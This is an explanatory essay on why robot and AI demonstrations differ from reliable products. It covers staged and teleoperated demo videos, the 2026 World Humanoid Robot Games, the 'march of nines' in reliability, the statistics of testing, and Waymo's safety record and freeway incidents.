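# From AI demonstrations to reliable products, and why the date for mastering robotics is uncertain

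## What is the difference between a demonstration and a product, and what would it mean to master robotics?

A demonstration is a showing of what an AI system or a robot can do, under conditions that the people showing it have chosen. A product is a system that customers rely on in their own conditions, with its makers answerable for failures. Years can separate the two. AI software has lately covered much of that distance quickly. Robots have not, and the people who build them disagree about how close they are, with some expecting a breakthrough around 2028. (A robot, in the definition of the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), is an engineered physical thing that can sense itself or its surroundings and act on the world. Self-driving cars count, and so do robot vacuum cleaners.)

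Weave Robotics, a home-robot start-up, makes Isaac 0, a machine that stands at a table and folds laundry. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company whose learned control software Weave uses, published a continuous video shot of a Weave robot at work in a San Francisco laundromat. The video shows that the robot can fold clothes, but a household that buys one pays roughly $8,000 for a machine that takes 30 to 90 minutes to fold the laundry and depends on remote human specialists when it gets stuck, as Jungco reported in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (2026).

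Now put that robot in a thousand homes. Suppose each home gives it 100 garments a week, and it folds 99 in every 100 without help. That leaves 1,000 garments a week for Weave's staff to rescue, through cameras in other people's houses. If it manages only 95 in 100, the staff have 5,000 to rescue. A short video could look the same in both cases. (Weave seems to be a long way from this scale. According to New Atlas' *$8,000 robot is ready to take over all laundry and bed-making duties*, the company claimed more than 2,000 hours of folding for customers in the five months after its February 2026 launch, a total that a single machine could have reached by running day and night.)

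Weave's first product also did less than the company had planned. On its page at the start-up investor Y Combinator, Weave promised a robot that would tidy up, fold laundry and look after the home on its own, with the first 30 shipping in autumn 2025. The following February, it shipped a stationary laundry-folding robot with people on call to help. That summer it began offering a successor that also clears clutter and makes beds, but this too may need a remote operator to finish the job.

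Reliability is the share of attempts, or the length of time, in which a system works as intended under stated conditions. The conditions matter because 99% on T-shirts that the maker picked is a different achievement from 99% on whatever is in the basket. Generalisation is success on objects, places or tasks that were not in the robot's training data.

An intervention is any moment when a person must help, correct or rescue the machine. Often the person does so by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot from a distance (developers also use teleoperation to record training data). Autonomy is the share of the work, usually of the working time, that the robot does with nobody controlling it. Physical Intelligence reports that a robot from Ultra, a company whose robots pack online orders in warehouses, worked a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of time, a person had control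 for about 17 minutes in an eight-hour shift. Autonomy does not measure reliability, since a robot may fold shirts badly all day without help, or fold them perfectly with frequent help from a remote operator.

Between demonstration and product, a robot usually goes through a pilot, a limited trial at a customer's site, often with the maker's staff present. Announcements tend to make pilots hard to distinguish from products. In November 2026, the logistics company GXO and the robot maker Apptronik agreed on up to 1,000 humanoids, robots of roughly human shape, for GXO's warehouses over four years. The rollout depends on the trials succeeding, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

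### Five milestones

Forecasts about robots often fail to distinguish five achievements. The first four are a robot doing a task once on camera, repeating it in tests, doing it dependably at one site, and doing it in places the robot has never been. The fifth is manufacturers building the robot cheaply enough, and in large enough numbers, for its use to spread.

Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) shows the gap between doing a task once and repeating it. Benjie Holson had published a list of household challenges for robots, with bronze, silver and gold tasks in five categories. The company trained its model further on each task, mostly with under nine hours of data for each, and filmed its robots going through a self-closing door, turning a key, washing a greasy pan and making a peanut butter sandwich. It reached gold in three categories and silver in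 the other two. The company reported an average success rate of 52%, which it had not tried to maximize. These tasks have now been shown once, but a robot that fails about half the time has not reached repeatability.

Ultra's packing robots are a fair example of dependability, or something near it, at one site. They handle real orders, and remote staff step in when the software fails, so customers' parcels still go out correctly. Earlier industrial buyers set a harsher standard. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had watched small companies try to sell them mobile robots, recalled in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that customers routinely rejected machines that ran flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in a corner or fell down the stairs. Buyers would forgive a misstep only if the robot went about six months between them. Research robots of the time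 could sometimes go days in an office corridor without getting confused, which was good for a laboratory but far too short for buyers. Remote help relaxes Moravec's criterion because nobody has to walk over and fetch the robot. It also shifts the cost of failures to the maker, which pays the remote staff.

Some robots of that era ran faultlessly for years, but on prearranged routes. A shifted bar code or a blocked corridor could make them fail, so they were dependable at one site but nearly helpless anywhere else. Working in unfamiliar places is a separate achievement, and there is less evidence for it. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two people from the company, gives success rates of 50% to 80% on tasks such as kitchen cleaning in new homes, up from near zero with earlier methods. The company was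 aiming for 98% to 99% before releasing robots to consumers.

The vacuum cleaner is the robot that has plainly spread. Moravec predicted in 2000 that it would probably be the first mass-market robot, and he was right. It probably helps that floors are flat and that a vacuum cleaner stuck under a sofa does no harm. More capable robots remain expensive. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review puts average selling prices for humanoids as high as $200,000 in 2024. Home robots generally start at around $19,000, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry*. Weave's $8,000 price is therefore low for the field, but still a major expense for most households.

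These milestones do not have to be reached in order. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, yet universities and research institutes still made up most of the customers, as The Next Web reported in *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'*. Factories can therefore mass-produce humanoids before the robots are dependable enough for ordinary buyers. Judging by shipments alone makes the field seem further along than judging by success rates in unfamiliar kitchens.

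### What would count as mastery

"Mastering robotics" has no agreed meaning, and the candidates lie very far apart.

Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, the Chinese company whose humanoids danced and did backflips at the Spring Festival television gala, has proposed a modest test. He says robots will have their "ChatGPT moment" when they can complete 80% of tasks through voice commands in 80% of unfamiliar environments, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026). The Next Web adds that the robot gets no training for the particular place beforehand. At a Beijing conference in August 2026, Wang described the moment more simply, as a robot entering a household it has never seen and doing roughly 80% of what people ask of it.

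Read literally, the 80/80 version is less demanding than the simpler one, because it lets a robot fail at everything in one home out of five. Its success rate across all homes could then be as low as 64% (0.8 × 0.8). Even the simpler version is lenient for a product, since a household that asks for ten chores a day would see about two go wrong. Neither version sets a condition on speed, price or how the robot fails, so leaving the plates in the sink counts the same as dropping them on the floor.

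Wang calls the threshold a tipping point for the industry and does not claim that reaching it would complete the work. In the same speech, he said that Unitree's robots are less efficient than human workers and need retraining for every new task, according to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from their "ChatGPT moment"* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Wang He, who founded the Beijing robotics company Galbot, uses a similar threshold of robots doing 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training.

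At the other extreme is the idea that robots will take over all physical labour. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, describes a widespread belief in San Francisco's AI circles that humanoids will cook, clean, fetch, carry and do everything else, including building more humanoids. Newman is sceptical of the timing. In his examples, a robot has to plumb a bathroom or repair an engine, and change its plan when a bolt sticks or a child runs into the kitchen. For a full takeover, robots would also have to work at about human speed and cost less than the people they replace, which Wang's test does not require. Otherwise, employers would have little reason to switch.

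Suppose that by the end of 2028 a humanoid robot can walk into most flats it has never seen and do four chores out of five, at a third of a person's pace, for the price of a car. Someone who predicted in 2026 that robotics would be "solved" by 2028 would be right if they meant Wang's test, but badly wrong if they meant the end of human physical labour. A forecast that gives a date but no test is therefore hard to score, and two people can argue at length about 2028 while expecting much the same machines.

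A definition between these extremes is more useful for weighing forecasts. From here on, "mastering robotics" means having robots that can do most of the physical work people do, in unfamiliar places, reliably and at a competitive cost. This is much stricter than 80/80, but it doesn't require a robot for every job.

### Why easy things are hard for robots

Computers have long beaten grandmasters at chess, yet folding laundry is still a frontier problem, a contrast known as Moravec's paradox. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers but could barely match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. In *Robots That Rove*, Moravec (1984) had earlier recalled early laboratory systems that could only "sometimes, with luck" find and grab a block on a table, even though they ran on more powerful computers than those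 that had mastered chess and calculus problems.

Moravec's explanation was evolution. Animals have spent hundreds of millions of years under pressure to see and move well, so people inherit a superb ability to do both and notice no effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people are bad at it, so it feels hard. In 2000, he estimated that imitating a whole human brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, roughly a million times what a personal computer could then do. He expected the gap to close in two or three decades.

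He was largely right about computing power. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, estimates that the brain performs between 100 trillion and 10,000 trillion operations a second, similar to a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Yet robots using modern AI still fail at about half of Holson's chores, so computing power alone can't be enough.

Erdil thinks the evolutionary account captures something important but is inadequate as it stands, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He thinks the strength of natural selection on a skill matters as well as its duration. Evolution must have shaped how the brain learns rather than writing the skills directly into it, because the human genome holds about 400 megabytes and the brain's connections hold perhaps 100 terabytes. Erdil suggests that the paradox surprises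 people because they judge a task's difficulty by how much individuals differ in their ability to do it. Nearly everyone can handle a cup and few can do research mathematics, so people assume that handling a cup is easy.

Another explanation of the paradox, from Physical Intelligence, is a shortage of data. Language models learn from what people have written down, and nobody posts detailed instructions for moving an arm across a greasy pan, partly because everyone can do it and partly because nobody knows how to put it into words. The company has an interest in this explanation because it sells learning from robot data, though that does not make it wrong. If the explanation is right, the difficulty should ease as the data accumulate.

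*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, from AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox and that a fair test would need a sample drawn from all tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Researchers find these dull or hopeless and discuss the rest, which makes it look as if what is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. This seems right as an objection to the paradox as a general law, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower observation that machines could solve olympiad mathematics problems before they could reliably wash dishes.

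The criticism is strongest on timing, because we can infer little about how long a skill will stay hard for machines from the fact that it is hard today. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning transformed it within a year or two around 2012. Holson designed his own list of tasks to need more than cameras and simple grippers, but robots with only that equipment did almost all of them on camera within three months. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. The videos show successful attempts, though, and the robots' average across attempts was that 52%.

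## What can a demonstration leave out?

A genuine video can still badly mislead viewers about a robot, because it rarely shows how many times the crew tried, how they prepared the room, or who was helping. We know that Physical Intelligence's robots fail at about half of Holson's chores only because the company published the figure.

### The best of many takes

Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of its attempts at a task, and its makers film ten attempts. The chance that all ten fail is 0.8^10, or about 11%, which leaves an 89% chance of at least one success to publish. A robot that succeeds 99% of the time would almost certainly give them one too, so we should expect a clip of a success from either robot.

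The table gives the same chance for other robots, along with the chance of ten successes in a row, assuming each attempt is independent of the others.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in ten takes | Ten successes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | about 1 in 10 trillion |
| 20% | 89% | about 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 99.9% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 90% | almost certain | 35% |
| 99% | almost certain | 90% |

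Newman warns that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts. A robot that works only 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 filmed attempts. Real crews can raise that chance by moving the lamp or the cup between takes.

The right-hand column shows why a long uncut run is much better evidence than a short clip. A robot that succeeds 20% of the time will almost never succeed ten times in a row, even if its makers try many times. But a robot that succeeds 90% of the time will do so in about one run in three, so ten straight successes can't distinguish it from a robot that succeeds 99% of the time. Proving a low failure rate takes far more trials. To judge a single clip, viewers would need to know how many takes there were and whether the makers had decided beforehand which one to show.

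### Cuts and speed

Cuts make it easier to show only successful takes. If a robot gets each of a chore's six steps right half the time, it will finish the whole chore in one attempt out of 64. If the crew films each step separately until it works, they need only about twelve short takes, and the edited result looks like one smooth performance. Newman links to a very impressive demonstration with "a suspiciously large number of camera cuts". Faster playback hides how slowly a robot works. At four times normal speed, a 12-minute job takes three minutes on screen, a difference that matters a good deal to a buyer comparing the robot with a paid worker. A caption giving the playback speed fixes this, but cuts are harder to make up for because the viewer would have to know what happened in each gap.

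Editing can also hide what input the machine received. In December 2023, Google published a video in which Gemini, its new AI model, seemed to follow live video and hold a spoken conversation about it. TechRadar's *That mind-blowing Gemini AI demo was staged, Google admits* reported that the small print on YouTube disclosed that Google had reduced the delays and shortened the answers. According to a company statement quoted by TechCrunch, the larger change was that staff had given the model still frames from the footage and text prompts.

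*How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's site, shows how much prompting helped Gemini. Given a picture of a fist, the model described someone knocking on a door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors after staff showed it pictures of all three hand shapes together and hinted that it was a game. Staff also gave it two worked examples before testing it on a trick with a ball under shuffled cups, and Chen acknowledges that it still did not always get the answer right.

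Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, defended the video as "completely real", saying that all the prompts and responses were real, according to Fortune (2023). They may well have been, but answering a typed question about chosen stills is easier than what viewers thought they were watching. BBB National Programs' *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video* (2024) records that an advertising watchdog later opened an inquiry and that Google agreed to unlist the standalone video. The watchdog did not rule on whether the video was misleading.

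### Rehearsed scenes and familiar objects

A robot can succeed on every take and still give a false impression of how well it would work in other conditions. *The physical AI deployment gap*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, lists questions that makers of robot videos find hard to answer, including what happens if someone moves the camera six inches to the left. Wang Xingxing of Unitree says that with enough training data, models can succeed nearly 100% of the time in controlled settings, but their performance can fall sharply when the object or the surroundings change, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* (2026). To judge whether a robot could handle such changes, a viewer needs to know who arranged the scene and whether the robot had trained on those objects in that room.

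Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 is the best-documented case of a prepared scene. Its opening text said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, tweeted that it did so with "no human input at all", according to Fortune (2023). Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, testified about the video in July 2022, in a lawsuit over a fatal crash. According to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, he said the car followed a predetermined route, which the team had mapped in 3D, from a house in Menlo Park to Tesla's headquarters in Palo Alto. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and a test car hit a fence in an attempt to show the car parking with nobody at the wheel.

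The reported testimony does not establish that anybody steered during the run that Tesla published, so the footage may be accurate. Elluswamy said the aim was to portray "what was possible to build into the system" rather than what customers could get in 2016. Musk had reportedly told staff that the publicity would present the video that way, but the video's opening text is only in the present tense, as The Drive pointed out. Viewers also needed to know that the car depended on a map of this one route, and how often a driver had stepped in before the successful run. Almost every demonstration omits the number of interventions. Without an account of the failures, nobody outside the company can tell whether a typical one was a missed turn or a crash into a fence.

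### The hidden operator

When a person secretly controls a robot, the audience misjudges what the demonstration shows. If a remotely controlled humanoid pours a drink, its motors, hands and cameras are good enough for the task, but there is almost no evidence about whether its own software could do it.

On October 10, 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids poured drinks and played rock, paper, scissors with guests at a company event in Burbank, California. *Tesla Optimus bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) cites unnamed insiders who said that employees elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions, although the robots walked under their own control. One said Elon Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks before the event, which left too little time to prepare the software. Musk did not mention the operators in his remarks, though at least one robot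 bartender told a guest that a human was assisting it. The following week, Milan Kovac, an engineer on the project, publicly acknowledged the human help (Axios, *Tesla Optimus humanoid robot needed human help at AI event*, 2024).

The omission affected professional judgements. Dan Ives, a financial analyst who attended, wrote that the robot was "potentially much closer to a reality" than people had thought. The investor Gene Munster said he had been "fooled", though he still thought the event showed the product's potential. This was also the first time that people outside Tesla could interact with Optimus directly. Letting outsiders try a robot is normally a good safeguard against staging, but it doesn't work if they don't know who is controlling the robot.

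By contrast, nobody has confirmed that a person was operating the robot that fell over in Miami. Tesla held an exhibition there on December 6 and 7, 2025, which *The Future of Autonomy Visualized* (Tesla, 2025) advertised as a journey inside the "digital mind" behind its driver-assistance system and Optimus. A short video shows an Optimus that had been handing out water bottles knock some over, raise both hands towards its head and topple backwards. Many people online concluded that a remote operator had taken off a virtual-reality headset without disconnecting first, and Gizmodo called this the most likely explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) wrote more cautiously in *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* that what happened was unknown and that Tesla had not immediately replied to questions.

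The suspicion is reasonable, given what happened in Burbank. But Tesla has also trained its robots on the movements of workers in headsets, so a policy (the learned program that chooses a robot's movements) could conceivably have picked up the gesture from them. Musk has said that AI alone controlled Optimus in some other appearances, including a kung fu display that October, but that does not establish who or what controlled it in Miami, which Tesla could have cleared up in one sentence.

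### What demonstrations are good for

One genuine success shows that a robot can do a task. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the post that set out his challenge, Holson called laundry-folding videos "super impressive" because a few years earlier nobody knew how to make a robot do that. He also thought that folding suits current techniques unusually well, so success at it is weak evidence that robots can do other chores. He partly addressed this problem by writing the task list himself, which stopped companies from choosing tasks that made their robots look good, though they could still choose which attempt to show.

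Demonstrations also attract recruits and investors. When Tesla first showed an Optimus prototype in 2022, the cheering crowd included many potential recruits, according to Fortune (2022), and three men had to carry a newer version onto the stage. *'The question is really just how long it will take'* (O'Brien, 2025) cites a McKinsey count of about 50 companies that had each raised at least $100 million to develop humanoids by late 2025. Few of these companies could have shown investors a finished product.

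Demonstrations do sometimes lead to products, though it can take years. O'Brien describes a museum in Mountain View, California, that exhibits the bubble-shaped self-driving car Google built as a prototype in 2014. Eleven years later, driverless cars from Google's affiliate Waymo were carrying passengers on the streets nearby. Someone who dismissed the prototype in 2014 would have been right that no product would arrive in the next few years, but wrong to dismiss the technology. Tesla's Optimus robot has yet to reach customers, and deliveries are now due in late 2027, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*.

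### Harder to stage: the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games

Robot makers have less control in a public contest because someone else sets the tasks, the robots perform in real time, and judges see the failures. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, which ended in Beijing on August 26, 2026, drew 666 teams and 2,056 robots to 51 events, including 30 sports and 21 simulations of work.

The rules dealt directly with hidden operators. Robots had to compete autonomously in all the sports except the 100-metre and 400-metre obstacle races, according to People's Daily's *A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026). In the work events teams could use remote control, but it halved their score. At the household contest, a single human intervention was enough for the judges to count the whole run as remote-controlled, as Tao (2026), in *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games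 leave stadium*, explained. (An operated robot that did everything could thus tie with an autonomous one that did half, so a medal alone doesn't reveal who was in control.)

If a clip of a robot race ends at the finish line, it leaves out what happens to the robots afterwards. The winning time in the robots' 100 metres fell from 21.50 seconds in 2025 to 8.64, well under Usain Bolt's human record of 9.58. But several runners, including the champion, crashed into a padded barrier beyond the finish line, some gave off sparks, and staff carried almost all of them away on stretchers, according to AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026).

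The work events produced some real successes. *Games close, China's humanoid robots race on* (Zhang, Tao and Sun, 2026) reports that Galbot's robots won the home, restaurant and retail contests while operating fully autonomously, and that the run in the home contest lasted more than 20 minutes. That contest included tidying, folding clothes, doing laundry and an unscheduled interruption to fetch a parcel. In the power-tool event, the winning hand drove 18 screws in five minutes without help, or about one every 17 seconds.

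Conditions were harder at a working Beijing fire station, where robots had 30 minutes to identify hazardous materials, shut three valves and put out a fire. Twelve teams competed there on August 16, and three finished. *23 humanoid robot teams compete in firefighting missions at 2nd WHRG* (Sun, 2026) reports that rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. The Tiangong team, which shares its name with the champion sprinter, completed one of the three tasks.

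Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, distinguishes sports displays, which show what a robot can do when everything goes right, from contests in everyday tasks, which show what happens when things go wrong. A Beijing official told Xinhua that performance on the field is itself evidence of commercial viability. That seems too strong, because teams could prepare for published tasks, a medal ranks robots without giving a success rate, and half an hour is a small part of a working day. Newman considers the Games harder to cherry-pick than company videos, but he also noticed "a lot of spectacular failures" in the few clips he watched, and those are probably the most useful footage from Beijing for judging the field.

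### Questions to ask of any demonstration

- How many attempts did the makers film, and how did they choose this one?
- Is the video continuous, and does it play at normal speed?
- Who picked the task, the objects and the room, and had the robot trained on them?
- Did a person control, correct or prompt the machine at any point?
- What did the failures look like, and who had to put them right?
- Can a customer get the same performance today?

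## Why does each further step in reliability take so much work?

Engineers often count reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, calls the route from a demonstration to a product a "march of nines". He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that a demo working 90% of the time has only the first nine, and that every nine after it takes the same amount of work (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*).

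Outsiders can easily miss progress in reliability. Going from 90% to 99% adds nine successes per hundred attempts, and going from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one, though each step eliminates 90% of the remaining failures.

Karpathy's evidence is his own experience at Tesla, where he recalled the team going through "maybe three nines or two nines" in about five years. He said he didn't know the exact number, and he didn't specify what the nines counted, which could have been miles, trips or individual manoeuvres. At that pace each nine takes 20 to 30 months, so a robot that works 90% of the time would need roughly three to five years to reach 99.9%. This is a useful rule of thumb, but it's a poor basis for predicting a date because it relies on one engineer's guess about one product.

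The rule also gives some reason for optimism. If each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work, then that amount of work cuts failures tenfold every time, which is much better than the diminishing returns engineers often face. A bigger team or better tools could also get the same work done sooner.

Patel objected that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which today's AI models provide from the start. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this they provide, because they still make many mistakes. In robotics, Patel's point seems strongest for the first nine, which means getting a robot to work 90% of the time. Training on pictures and text can help a model recognise a mug it has never seen, but it probably helps less with judging how hard to grip the mug when it's wet.

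### Long tasks and second chances

Physical chores have many steps, and a robot has to get all of them right. If a chore has 20 steps and the robot succeeds at each 99% of the time, independently of the others, it finishes the chore 82% of the time (0.99^20). If it succeeds at each step 99.9% of the time, it finishes 98% of the time. To finish 99% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99.95% per step, or one error in 2,000 steps.

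This assumes that a single error ruins the chore. People constantly make small errors and correct them, and a robot that can do the same doesn't need to be nearly as reliable at each step. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds 99% of the time, and the robot notices 90% of its failed steps and retries each of those once. The share of steps that end in failure then drops from 1% to about 0.11%, and the robot finishes 98% of its chores.

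| Success per step | 20-step chore, no retries | 20-step chore, 90% of failures noticed and retried once |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 68% |
| 95% | 36% | 86% |
| 99% | 82% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99.8% |

The ability to recover adds almost a whole nine of reliability here, and building it in may be easier than making every step ten times more reliable. But the robot can only retry if the failure hasn't ruined the object it is handling, so it can recover from dropping a shirt but not an egg.

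Real failures are not independent, either. If the robot missed a glass because its camera can't see clear glass, it will probably miss again. If half of the failures it notices have a lasting cause like this, the robot finishes only 89% of its chores instead of 98%.

The simple calculation can also be too pessimistic when failures are dependent. Suppose a robot works perfectly in 99 homes out of 100 and fails at everything in the last, where the lighting confuses it. Its average success per step is 99%, but it finishes 99% of all chores, rather than the 82% that the simple calculation gives. Retrying doesn't help the household where it fails. If a maker publishes only the average per step, buyers can't tell this robot from one whose failures are spread evenly across homes.

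The way a robot completes one step can also make later steps fail. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, describes how small errors build up when a single policy carries out a long task. Developers can instead chain together short skills that each work well, but these often fail in sequence because one skill leaves things in a state that the next can't handle. For example, a robot may pick up a hammer successfully but hold it by the head, which leaves it unable to drive a nail. Agia's method estimates the chance that the whole sequence will succeed and chooses each movement to raise that chance, so the robot picks up the hammer by the handle.

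### The long tail

The long tail is the large set of situations that are each rare but together common. Suppose a laundry robot fails on 10% of garments, and half of those failures come from inside-out sleeves. Its engineers will notice the problem within an hour or two, and fixing it will halve the failure rate.

Suppose the robot handles 99% of garments correctly, and its failures on the other 1% come from 1,000 different situations, each occurring once in 100,000 garments. One might be a bib with magnets, and another a sock stuck to the gripper by static. To reach 99.9%, the engineers have to fix 900 of these situations, and each fix raises the success rate by a thousandth of a percentage point.

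Rare faults are also slow to find. To collect ten examples of a fault that occurs once in 20 garments, an engineer needs about 200 garments. If the fault occurs once in 10,000, that rises to about 100,000 garments, which at five minutes each would keep one robot running day and night for almost a year. Checking the fix takes similar effort, unless the team understands the fault well enough to recreate it on purpose. A change that fixes a rare fault can also break something that used to work, so the team has to keep retesting the common cases.

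If every rare fault needed its own fix, each nine would take more work than the last, and Karpathy's rule would be too optimistic. The rule can hold only if single improvements remove many rare faults at once. Developers hope that models trained on large and varied data will make this possible. For example, a robot that has learned how cloth behaves shouldn't need a separate fix for every kind of garment.

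Agia doubts that data alone will be enough. However large and varied the training data, he argues, a robot working in everyday places will eventually meet situations that lead it into error. He points to self-driving, where he thinks reliability came from many safeguards working together and not from any one kind of model or from more data. (His thesis is about such safeguards, so his emphasis is not surprising.)

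A recent case supports him. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). Similar incidents in May had already led Waymo to suspend freeway rides and make corrections. Separately, a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the driverless cars from freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

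Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It had already reported more than 270 million driverless miles, but a large total can include little experience of any particular situation. Most of those miles were probably on ordinary streets, because the company began offering freeway trips to passengers in California only in November 2025. Construction closures can also look quite different from one another.

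### How many trials does proof take?

A team that has built a reliable robot still has to show that it is reliable. If a robot fails with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of *n* straight successes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 1%, the chance of 300 straight successes is about 5%. A team that sees 300 straight successes can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

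To show a failure rate below 0.1%, the maker needs about 3,000 straight successes, or 250 hours of testing at five minutes each. Every further nine multiplies the testing by ten. (A handy shortcut is to divide three by the failure rate.)

A good robot can easily fail such a test. One that works 99.9% of the time, failing a tenth as often as the claim allows, still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 attempts. The maker could then continue the test, but would need about 470 attempts in total, with only that one failure, to make the same claim.

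Using a fleet makes testing faster, since 250 robots can complete 3,000 five-minute trials in an hour. But robots tested for an hour in one building will not encounter many kinds of laundry basket, and the result applies only to the software tested. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's constantly changing software and vehicles make it hard to draw firm conclusions from past miles. Strictly, the count should restart from zero after every update, though few engineers would discard all the earlier evidence after a small change.

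The problem is worst where failures are rare and terrible. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the policy institute RAND asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. American drivers were then involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

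That is the easiest case, because it assumes a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a company would need to drive 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same hundred cars, to show that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are safer, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the cars were only 5% better, the distance would rise to 215 billion miles, because smaller improvements take much more driving to detect. They concluded that companies could not prove the cars' safety through test driving alone before releasing them to the public.

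One way to collect enough miles is to release the cars gradually and count the miles they drive in service. Waymo's 270 million miles almost exactly match RAND's smallest estimate of the distance needed to demonstrate safety, which looked out of reach in 2016. But Waymo drove those miles with passengers on board, so they could not have proved the cars safe before the service began.

Companies can also count less severe events, which happen often enough to measure. By Kalra and Paddock's figures, a company would need 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its cars match the human rate of reported injuries, compared with 275 million miles without a death to show the same for deaths. Waymo had driven about 5.4 million miles in Atlanta by its June 2026 update, enough to establish that its cars had 86% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 94% fewer in which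 an airbag went off.

Typical drivers would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over the same distance. A car no safer than a typical driver would have had a 30% chance of avoiding such crashes entirely, so the Atlanta miles alone aren't enough to show whether Waymo prevents them.

Using minor crashes to predict fatal ones assumes that the two rise and fall together. That seems reasonable for human drivers, but a machine might almost never have a minor crash and still, very occasionally, do something disastrous that no person would. A maker of home robots could likewise count dropped dishes and unexpected bumps, but it would have to find out whether these predict injuries.

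Simulation is the third reply, and Kalra and Paddock recommended it themselves. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes tens of billions of simulated miles, with an automated critic that looks for bad driving. Waymo found that replaying recordings was not enough, because the recorded traffic does not react to the car. In its newer simulations, other vehicles react when the car brakes or swerves. Engineers can then stage a rare event, such as a driver cutting across three lanes, as often as they like.

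Simulation makes rare events easy to test, but only if the simulator can produce them and gets the details right. Waymo described this system in August 2026, and its cars drove into the construction closure in November. Simulated testing didn't prevent this, and we can't tell from outside whether the simulations had left out that kind of closure or had included it but the fix didn't work.

### How many nines are enough?

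How reliable a robot needs to be depends on how much harm a failure does and on who is there to put it right. A robot that clears away 1,000 dishes a week at 99% reliability gets ten wrong. If it leaves those ten on the table, someone in the household spends a minute or two clearing them. If it drops and breaks them, the household has to replace ten dishes a week. And if one in a thousand of its failures scalds somebody, that will happen about once every two years, which nobody would accept from a kitchen appliance.

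Karpathy thinks self-driving took so long largely because failure has such serious consequences. Patel put the human standard at roughly one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. Reimer expects the public to demand more from machines than from people, and says driverless cars will have to be "magnitudes safer" to spread.

When failures do little harm and develop slowly, human helpers can make up for some of the missing reliability. If a company runs 100 robots and each needs three minutes of help an hour, the total is 300 minutes an hour, which would keep five operators busy without a break.

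In practice five operators would not be enough, because several robots will sometimes need help at once. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula predicts that about one in three will have to wait when seven operators are on duty, and about one in six when there are eight. The company also has to cover breaks and night shifts. If engineers cut the help each robot needs to 18 seconds an hour, the work would fill only half of one operator's time. This is one reason an extra nine of reliability can be worth a lot of money even if customers never notice it.

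In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The assistants answer questions that a car sends in ambiguous situations, and the car's software can reject their advice. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

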